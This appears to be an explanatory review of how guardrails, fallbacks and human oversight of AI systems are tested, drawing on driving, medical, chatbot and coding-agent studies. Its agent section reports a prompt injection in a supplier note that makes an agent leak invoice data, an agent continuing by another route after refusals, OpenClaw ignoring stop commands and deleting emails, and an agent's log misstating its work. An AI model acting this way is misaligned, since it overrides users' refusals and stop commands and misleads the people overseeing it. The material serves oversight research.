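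Some guardrails also make errors more common in what a person sees, because they pass on only the doubtful cases. Pesenti and colleagues tested three such methods on chest X-rays. The methods referred about 10% of all images to a person, but 38% to 48% of images in the rarer class.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards can weaken the effect of rarity. Low-stakes experiments may therefore exaggerate the rarity effect, as well as over-reliance.

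Planted errors may make users more alert only to errors of the same kind. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. Students who also saw 50 extra displays spread through the task, each containing a T and followed by feedback, found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. When there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the extra displays. A further experiment suggested that the extra displays worked by making the targets seem more common. Planting many recipes with almonds may therefore make users more alert to almonds but not to marzipan.

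### Relying on another checker

People may also relax because they know something else is checking. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested 42 students, who looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed that a robot had inspected the boards first, and saw its red marks around the defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the task, but five defects in the last quarter were unmarked. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and those who worked with the robot found 3.3.

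Both groups looked at nearly all of each board and spent about the same amount of time on it. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, testers who measured vigilance by reading time or scrolling would have missed the drop in attention.

The robot was still a great help. Students who worked alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects each. Those with the robot missed an average of 1.7 of the five unmarked defects, and if they accepted all its correct marks, they missed nothing else. The size of the drop in vigilance is uncertain because the group was so small and only five defects were unmarked, but even with a much larger drop, they would still have missed fewer defects than the students who worked alone.

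People may also search less when they know a check will follow. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image when they knew a detection tool would mark it afterwards. Similarly, a user might skim a shopping list if she expects the app to check it for allergens at checkout.

Other experiments found little or no harm from a second checker. In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people searched images for rare targets, alone or as one of two inspectors. When partners could not see each other's marks, neither showed signs of making less effort. Second inspectors who could see the first inspectors' marks spent less time on the images but found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

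The second checkers in that study followed a person, not software. Complacency may also depend on how good the first checker is. Cymek cites an earlier experiment in which people who checked a document after a highly reliable reader spent less time on it and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable reader did not. If the same is true of software, better guardrails will make users more complacent but also leave them fewer errors to miss.

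### When the guardrail blocks something good

A guardrail also fails if it blocks a safe recipe. To recover, the user must realise that something is missing, suspect that the block was a mistake and find a way around it. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared several commercial guardrails and concluded that stronger security often makes a system less useful. They work for Enkrypt AI, whose own product was in the comparison.

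Recovering from a false alert can be hard. When the prescribing software wrongly flagged a safe medicine that the patient needed, students left it out in 64.3% of cases. Without alerts, they left out the corresponding safe medicine in 7.4% of cases. The false alert linked to the drug reference, which would have shown that the warning was wrong.

Letting users override blocks creates the opposite risk. Suppose the planner's guardrail blocks 15 of the 20 recipes with nuts, and 4 of the other 5 escape. It also blocks so many safe recipes that the woman gets used to pressing "show anyway". If she overrides 6 of the 15 correct blocks and cooks those recipes, 10 escape in total, more than the 8 that escaped with no guardrail. Testers should count a block towards g only if the user doesn't override it, and report how often users override both correct and mistaken blocks. Frequent overriding isn't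 inevitable. The medical students overrode correct alerts in only 8.3% of cases, even though half of the patients with alerts had a false one.

The wording of a refusal affects whether the user can tell that something is missing. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate chatbot responses, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Participants played the part of someone with either a harmless or a harmful reason for asking. Each response took one of five forms:

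- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- an offer of help with a safer topic
- a vague answer that left out the useful details without admitting it, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance
- a full answer

People liked full answers best. Among the refusals, they preferred the vague answer. It lowered their ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The same was true of transparency, even though the vague answer hid that the chatbot was holding something back. Whether the person's reason for asking was harmless or harmful made little difference to the ratings overall.

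Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer as a way to keep users both safe and satisfied. But they measured what people thought of the responses, not whether anyone went on to find the missing information. The vague answer could be the worst of the refusals for recovery. Suppose the woman has eaten an almond by mistake and asks how soon to use her adrenaline injector, and a filter for medical advice reduces the reply to general remarks about allergies. She may think she has her answer, whereas a flat refusal would at least prompt her to look at the leaflet or call an ambulance.

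Testers can measure how well people recover from a guardrail's mistakes by deliberately blocking some legitimate requests, then recording how many users get what they need from another source and how long it takes. They would need to use requests where a delay is harmless.

### Guardrails whose judgements change

A guardrail's block rate g can vary with what else is in the text it receives, because many guardrails are themselves language models. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's request before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such additions affect five guardrail models, three from the Llama Guard series and two gpt-oss models. It gave them 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless passages from Wikipedia.

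The guardrails changed their verdict on 10.9% of the requests on average, even though the passages did not make the requests safer. In 72% of these changes, a correct verdict became a wrong one. When the guardrails judged chatbots' answers instead of users' requests, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts, and 64% of the changes that the researchers checked by hand were for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and adding more made little difference. Instructions to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes in most cases but did not solve the problem.

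The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts on 1,569 safe requests, but two-thirds of these changes were corrections. Harmless text seems to have pushed the guardrails towards judging requests safe, which reduced wrongful blocks but let more harmful requests through. Testers who measured only one of these mistakes would have concluded that the passages either improved the guardrails or made them worse, depending on which mistake they measured.

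The least stable model, Llama Guard 4, changed 24% of its verdicts on harmful requests, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse, so the share it identified fell by about 19 percentage points. A similar drop could turn a useful guardrail in the meal planner into a harmful one. If the guardrail blocked 65% of the 20 recipes with nuts in a test without documents, and the user missed 80% of the rest, between 5 and 6 would escape. If g then fell to 46% once the planner started looking up recipes online, between 8 and 9 would escape, slightly more than with no guardrail. Testers therefore need to measure g in the finished product, with the kinds of documents it will retrieve.

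## How are fallbacks and fail-safes tested with people?

When an AI system fails mid-task, its users need another way to finish, or at least a way to keep the failure from causing harm. Testers test these fallbacks and fail-safes by making the system fail on purpose while people are using it. Automated driving is the best-studied case, because a driver may have only seconds to take over. In machine learning generally, researchers have left recovery under unexpected conditions "largely unaddressed" in their evaluations, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

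### Ways out of a failure

A system that fails can hand the task to someone else, give it back to the user, carry on with fewer functions, decline to answer, or stop. Each can go wrong in a different way, as the meal planner shows.

| Path | In the meal planner | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a person | A dietitian takes over the chat | The dietitian doesn't see the earlier messages about the allergy |
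| Return to manual work | The woman plans dinner from a cookbook | She is out of practice and forgets that marzipan contains almonds |
| Simpler mode | The app offers only 50 recipes that a dietitian has checked | She doesn't notice the change and asks for substitutions that nobody has checked |
| Declining to answer | The app says that it cannot give her a nut-free recipe | She asks another chatbot, which doesn't know about her allergy |
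| Safe stop | The app suspends her grocery orders | She finds out when the delivery doesn't arrive |

The system or the user has to trigger a fallback or fail-safe when it is needed, and the user has to know that something has changed. Whoever takes over needs the right information and enough skill, and there must be enough people to cope if many users need help at once. A safe stop requires the least from the user when the system fails, but someone still has to deal with the stopped system afterwards.

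### Injecting a fault

To test what happens when the meal planner loses its ingredient database, testers can cut the connection while participants are planning a dinner, at a moment they can't predict. One group sees a notice that the database is unavailable. For a second group, the app guesses the ingredients without showing a notice, so testers can see whether people notice the failure on their own. A third group works from a cookbook throughout, as a baseline.

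The testers then record whether the fallback starts, how long the transfer takes and how good the dinner plan is afterwards. Timing each stage separately helps them find the delay. If a user takes eight minutes to notice the fault and one minute to open the cookbook, a faster way to reach the cookbook will hardly help her. Some sessions should contain no fault, so that testers can count how often people abandon a working system.

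*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar plan, run in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Participants did a memory task while the car drove itself. Between 30 and 60 seconds into each automated stretch, the car asked them to take over because there was a collision ahead, seven seconds away at the current speed. The random timing kept them from predicting the exact moment. But after the first few of their nine takeovers, they knew another request would come within a minute, whereas drivers on a real motorway may go months without one.

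### When the car asks the driver to take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers requested by the car. It cites a meta-analysis in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data from four manufacturers' real vehicles gave averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those drivers may have been quicker because they expected to intervene.

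A driver's time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. Experimenters often set it at seven seconds, well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. If 90 drivers take 2 seconds and 10 take 9 seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds, but a seven-second budget is too short for one driver in ten. Testers therefore need to report the slowest responses as well as the average.

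A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one either. In one experiment in the review, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds and 2.89 when they had seven. Having less time makes people react faster, but also tends to make them drive worse afterwards. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover was safe, and lists measures of what happens next, such as how sharply the driver brakes and how much room the car leaves around an obstacle.

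A test that measures only how quickly drivers take over from an automated car can miss the errors they make. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 people who slept in a simulator for up to an hour while the car drove itself. The car then raised the backrest, sounded a warning and gave them 30 seconds to take over before it would stop. People woken from deeper sleep made more driving errors than people who had been awake, but they did not take over significantly more slowly. Only those woken from light sleep were clearly slower.

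The participants had slept only about four hours the night before, so the effects may be weaker in rested drivers. Pilots face a similar problem, and aviation guidelines recommend that they wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. Tomzig and colleagues describe a 2011 Air Canada flight on which the first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking. Seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed, and investigators found that grogginess after sleep was the main cause.

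Giving every driver much more time doesn't solve the problem, because a driver who gets a request very early may see nothing wrong on the road and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. In the experiments they compared, drivers took about 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended time budgets left an average of 6.0 seconds for what they did next.

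### When the car fails silently

If automation fails without a takeover request, the driver has to notice the failure before responding to it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, got a very different result. In their simulator, an automated steering error on a bend made the car drift towards the edge of the road. Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But each trial lasted 15 seconds and contained a steering error, and the drivers' only job was to keep the car on the road, apart from a listening task in some trials. The result therefore shows how well people can correct a failure they are waiting for.

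The experiment also showed how drivers use extra time. If T is the number of seconds between the failure and the moment the car would leave the road, the average driver took over with about

0.33 + 0.36 × T

seconds to spare. With five seconds available, that leaves a margin of about 2.1 seconds, and the driver has used the other 2.9. Each additional second of warning from the road itself added only about a third of a second to the margin, because drivers responded more slowly to gentler drifts. Listening for target letters and counting them reduced the margin by about a tenth of a second.

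Most of the variation in the margin was within individual drivers rather than between them, so an employer couldn't solve the problem by hiring only people who passed a single takeover test. Almost everyone in the experiment stayed on the road, but when Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate plausible failures on real roads, the model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested less predictable failures. In the study, 48 drivers each took a simulated city drive of about half an hour, during which the car failed to respond to six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events in the published summary (about 15%). On average, they took over with 1.1 seconds left before a collision. They did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at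 first. Three-quarters of the drivers had a display showing what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both, but the displays made no clear overall difference to how often drivers took over.

The 15% probably understates how many of these drivers would have crashed. The simulator paused when a driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down, then skipped the rest of the event as though the driver had avoided the hazard. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes half a second before impact is about 7 metres from the pedestrian and needs around 12 metres to stop, even when braking hard. That driver would hit the pedestrian but be counted as a success. To find out whether a fallback works, testers need to let the event run to its end.

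Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, let the events run to their end on a test track with real cars. After half an hour of highly reliable automated driving, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

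These failure rates come from different tasks, so expectation alone can't explain the gap between 0.25% and 75%. Still, the test-track result is the closest to what an owner of such a car would face, because the failure came after a long period without problems. It also shows that a camera that tracks the driver's gaze can't establish that the driver is ready to take over.

### The United Nations rule on lane keeping

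*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what an automated lane-keeping system must do if the driver doesn't take over. It applies to cars that drive themselves within a lane on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

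When the system detects a failure or an unexpected situation it can't handle, it must ask the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. It must make the request more urgent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", the regulation's term for switching on the hazard lights and slowing to a standstill. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

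At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the car travels more than half a kilometre after the request unless it slows down earlier. For a foreseeable event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. An unexpected obstacle may be much closer, so the regulation also requires emergency braking or an evasive manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

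The system must also check that the driver can respond. It needs at least two signs of this, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, from the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't have them, it must warn the driver immediately, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. If a driver loses consciousness just after giving both signs, the car could drive on for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request and at least 10 more before it starts to slow down. That is at least 55 seconds in all, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h. This is acceptable only if the automation keeps working properly during the wait, as the regulation requires.

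Most drivers in the experiments needed less than ten seconds to touch the controls. But the safe stop only protects people when the driver does nothing. A startled driver who grabs the wheel and steers can switch the system off before understanding the situation. The time limits also start only when the system detects a problem, so they don't help when it fails without detecting one.

### Handing a patient over to a nurse

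Chatbots that hand difficult conversations to staff have the same detection problem. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports on AI systems connected with nursing. Two of the reports tested handover with real patients.

In one study, 2,164 outpatients dealt either with a nurse or mainly with a voice chatbot at a hospital's reception. When the chatbot's software detected that an answer was uncertain, a nurse immediately reviewed or changed it. Patients in the chatbot group were more satisfied and had to repeat questions less often, and experts rated the two groups' answers as similarly safe. But when researchers later reviewed the conversations, they found 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers, six of which the software had not flagged. Nurses had no reason to check those six, so only the patient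 could have caught them.

Six misses out of 40 is 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%. The trial also didn't measure how quickly nurses responded or how much work the arrangement created for them.

The other system telephoned patients before medical procedures, gave them approved instructions and passed their concerns to nurses. It made 1,606 calls, and a registered nurse reviewed every one. This way, staff can catch problems that the software doesn't flag, but each call adds to their work. Researchers estimated that nurses spent 8.9 minutes on each call, compared with the 20 minutes that nurses said they usually needed. The true time may be longer, because the researchers based their estimate on when nurses signed off reports and excluded gaps of 40 minutes or more. At 8.9 minutes per call, one nurse could review about 54 calls in an eight-hour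 shift.

Neither result shows how well a nurse takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong. To test that, researchers could have actors play patients, make the chatbot fail at a set point, and vary whether the nurse receives nothing, a summary or the full transcript. They would then record how long the patient waited, which questions the nurse had to ask again, and whether the nurse corrected what the chatbot had told the patient. A summary written by the failing chatbot needs a separate condition, because it may leave out the mistake that caused the handover.

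### When everyone needs help at once

A fallback that works for one user may fail when hundreds need it at once. Suppose ten reviewers take over cases that an AI system can't handle, and each deals with six an hour. Together they can handle 60 cases an hour, which is how many they normally receive. If a fault sends them 300 in one hour, 240 will still be waiting at the end of it.

If no more cases came in, the reviewers would need another four hours to clear the backlog. If cases keep arriving at the usual 60 an hour, the reviewers will never catch up, because they have no spare capacity. If the usual load were 40 an hour instead, they could clear 20 cases from the backlog each hour and finish it in 12 hours.

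The average delay also doesn't show how long urgent cases wait. If the 300 cases arrive evenly over the hour and reviewers take them in order, only the first 40 reach a reviewer within half an hour. If 15 of the 300 are urgent and spread evenly among the rest, about two of them would be in that first 40. Reviewers could start on every urgent case within about ten minutes of its arrival if the system could identify them, but the fault that caused the surge may also have damaged the system's ability to tell which cases are urgent. Working faster is also risky, because finishing 300 cases in an hour would leave reviewers two minutes per case instead of ten.

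A surge of this kind happened in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat traffic lights that have lost power as four-way stops, but sometimes a car sends a request for confirmation before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

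The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also slowed the hotline that emergency crews use to reach the company. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

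A car that stops and asks for help when unsure is behaving as designed, but when many cars do this on the same streets, stopping is no longer the least harmful option. A test with one car and one remote operator could not have revealed this, because the power cut made many cars need help at the same time. Testers can instead replay a day's requests to real staff at five or ten times the normal rate, and see how long urgent cases wait and whether staff start approving requests without checking them. They should test the emergency hotline under the same load, since it may depend on the same people.

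### Going back to work without the AI

Manual work is a useful fallback only if people can still do it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using records from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

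The drop of six percentage points is consistent with the doctors having become used to the AI's help. But as in the Duolingo experiment, other changes between the two periods may explain part of it, and the study did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI. A stronger test would also follow doctors who never received the AI, and measure both groups' unaided performance before and after the first group started using it.

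Testers also need to distinguish staff who have lost a skill from staff who are only out of practice. Suppose an insurance office has used AI to sort its claims for two years. The testers switch it off for a week, give the staff closed claims with known correct outcomes, and compare their work with samples from before the office adopted the AI. If the staff make many mistakes on Monday and few by Wednesday, they needed practice, and a regular morning without the AI might be enough. If they are still making many on Friday, they may need retraining, and new employees who have never sorted claims by hand may need to learn from the beginning. The drill should include difficult claims, because people who can sort the easy ones may still be unable to manage the harder ones that the AI used to handle.

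Even a well-tested fallback will sometimes start too late to prevent harm, and someone then has to put things right with the person harmed. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports and found none that had evaluated who is responsible for an AI-related error or how the patient obtains redress. A hospital could test this in a simulation where a chatbot gives a wrong instruction to an actor playing a patient. Testers would leave the error uncorrected until the imaginary harm had occurred, then record how long someone took to tell the patient, correct the medical record and accept responsibility for the complaint.

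## Can people correct or stop an AI agent while it is acting?

In recent tests, people supervising AI agents approved between about a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the actions they should have refused. An agent's mistakes are harder to recover from than a chatbot's bad advice because the agent takes the actions itself. Later steps build on earlier errors, some actions can't be undone, and the user sees only part of the work.

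### A wrong invoice at step 7 of 12

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to bill a client, and the agent does the job in 12 steps of ten seconds each. At step 3, it fetches a different client's hours. It uses them to calculate the total, creates the invoice at step 6 and emails it at step 7. It then records the sale, updates the client's balance, marks the hours as billed, schedules a payment reminder and writes a summary. Each step after step 3 is correct in itself but uses the wrong hours.

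Even a reliable agent will often make a mistake somewhere in a long task. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 12-step task without a mistake only 78% of the time.

The bookkeeper spots the error 85 seconds into the run, during step 9, and presses stop. The agent finishes that step and two more before it halts. Testers can describe what happened with four measures:

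- **Errors noticed before the first irreversible step.** This is the share of errors that users spot before the agent does something they can't take back. The bookkeeper noticed this one after the email had gone, so it counts as a miss.
- **Delay between error and interruption.** The agent finished fetching the wrong hours at 30 seconds and she pressed stop at 85, a delay of 55 seconds.
- **Steps completed after a stop command.** The agent completed three: steps 9, 10 and 11.
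- **Share of changes restored.** The agent made six changes: the invoice file, the email, the sale, the balance, the billed hours and the reminder. She reverses all of them except the email, which is 83%.

Despite the 83% figure, the client still has the wrong invoice, so testers need to weight changes by severity, as they do with escapes.

A slow stop also leaves the user less time to notice an error. Because this agent takes up to three steps to halt, the bookkeeper would have had to press stop within 10 seconds of the error to prevent the email. If it halted at the end of the current step, she would have had 30 seconds.

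### Four powers and how to test them

A user can correct an agent by editing its plan, approving or refusing a step, interrupting the run, or undoing its effects, and each of these methods needs its own test.

| Power | What the bookkeeper could do | How testers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the plan | Add a step in which the agent shows her the hours | Put an error in the plan, then record whether users change it and whether the agent follows the change |
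| Approve a step | Refuse permission to send the email | Mix harmful requests with harmless ones and count how many of each users approve |
| Interrupt the run | Press stop | Make the agent go wrong at a set step, then time the user's reaction and the agent's halt |
| Undo the effects | Delete the false sale and reset the balance | Save a copy of all files and accounts, then compare it with what the user restores |

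Being able to review an agent's plan doesn't make up for being unable to correct or stop the agent while it acts. A bookkeeper could read the plan carefully and find nothing wrong with the step "fetch the client's hours", because the error arises only when the agent carries it out.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found at least four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Reviewing can reveal an error that the user cannot reverse, so testers should separately measure whether users can undo errors.

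People seem to reject plans more often than individual steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. Neither figure measures how often users catch mistakes, because most permission requests probably concern routine commands, and users can reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

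### Approving each step

Anthropic tested permission prompts on 1,053 paid professional testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

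Adding a person to the automated check would have made almost no difference. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and people refused only 6 of those. Together, the check and the people would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers weren't working on their own code, which gave them less reason to be careful. Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands in this test, but Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked.

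Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

People may also approve harmful actions because the approval request contains too little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the detailed invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and the user can't tell that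 the file contains the detailed data without seeing the earlier steps.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
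| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The fuller prompts made people better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, not just more suspicious. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the consequence view. It is less clear that the consequence view is better than the log, because the difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

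The fuller prompts also took more effort. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take the user nearly 28 minutes, compared with less than 14 for the short descriptions. Few people would keep this up all day, especially if almost every request were safe.

Asking users to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged every action and blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. For another group, an AI model allowed eight actions automatically and left the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked the seven 53.9% of the time.

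A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 39.6% of excessive actions, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask" and participants approved two-thirds of those they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment can't confirm this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

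Not every approval in Yan's experiment was an oversight. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many users would welcome. Testers could distinguish oversights from deliberate approvals by asking participants afterwards whether they had realised the action went beyond the request.

Outside the laboratory, many users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that missing or inadequate review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For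 example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw one-line command.

A correct refusal may not prevent the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, quotes one whose agent continued by another route after they refused several requests. Testers should therefore keep logging after the user clicks "deny", as they should after "accept".

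### Interrupting a run

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual steps and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (the agent's work between two user messages) to about 9%.

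Experienced users may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step. But the figures don't show how many interruptions corrected an error, or how many errors occurred without an interruption. Users also have little time to react. Half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, which is shorter than the 55 seconds the bookkeeper needed.

A stop button helps only if users know when to check what the agent is doing. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports an initial study of eight people, six of whom said they were still unsure when to check the agent's work even though they could take control.

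The stop command also has to work. In the email-deletion incident mentioned earlier, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to ask before acting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost this instruction when it condensed the conversation history. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that the agent did not obey repeated commands to stop and deleted hundreds of emails before Yue physically intervened.

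The model has to interpret a stop command typed into a chat like any other message, whereas a button that cuts off the agent's access to a mailbox works regardless of how the model responds. Testers should try both at several points in a run, including after the agent has condensed its record of the run. They should count the agent's effects as well as its steps, because a single step can delete 500 emails.

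### Undoing what the agent has done

Restoring everything from a backup can create new errors. Suppose a colleague enters two payments in the accounts while the agent is working on the invoice. If the bookkeeper restores that morning's backup, she removes the false sale but also loses both payments. Testers should therefore report both the share of harmful changes that users reverse and the share of good changes that they lose.

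Actions that are harder to undo also deserve more attention beforehand. Anthropic graded the harm in its flagged sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. The bookkeeper would get an ordinary prompt for the accounts entry and one with a stronger warning for the email.

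Published user studies cover undoing an agent's actions much less than approving them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) observed 12 employees of a technology company using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. Users could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Four of them also wanted to return to the step where the agent had gone wrong, change it and continue from there. This would save them from starting again, but it would not recall an email the agent had already sent.

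### Reviewing the finished work

Many users prefer to leave the agent alone and check the result, but a wrong result can look right. In one of the Magentic-UI tasks, the agent had to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three of those users noticed, and they still didn't get the right answer.

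The agent's own account of its work can also mislead users. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart when there were only two, and the user believed the log.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often such reviews fail. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks per person, the agent's code contained a planted error but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

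In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than the required automatic check. But 23 of the 43 failures came after only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In another five, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In five more, their test exposed the error but they didn't recognise it, and in four they recognised it but failed to fix it. In the remaining six, they did no extra checking.

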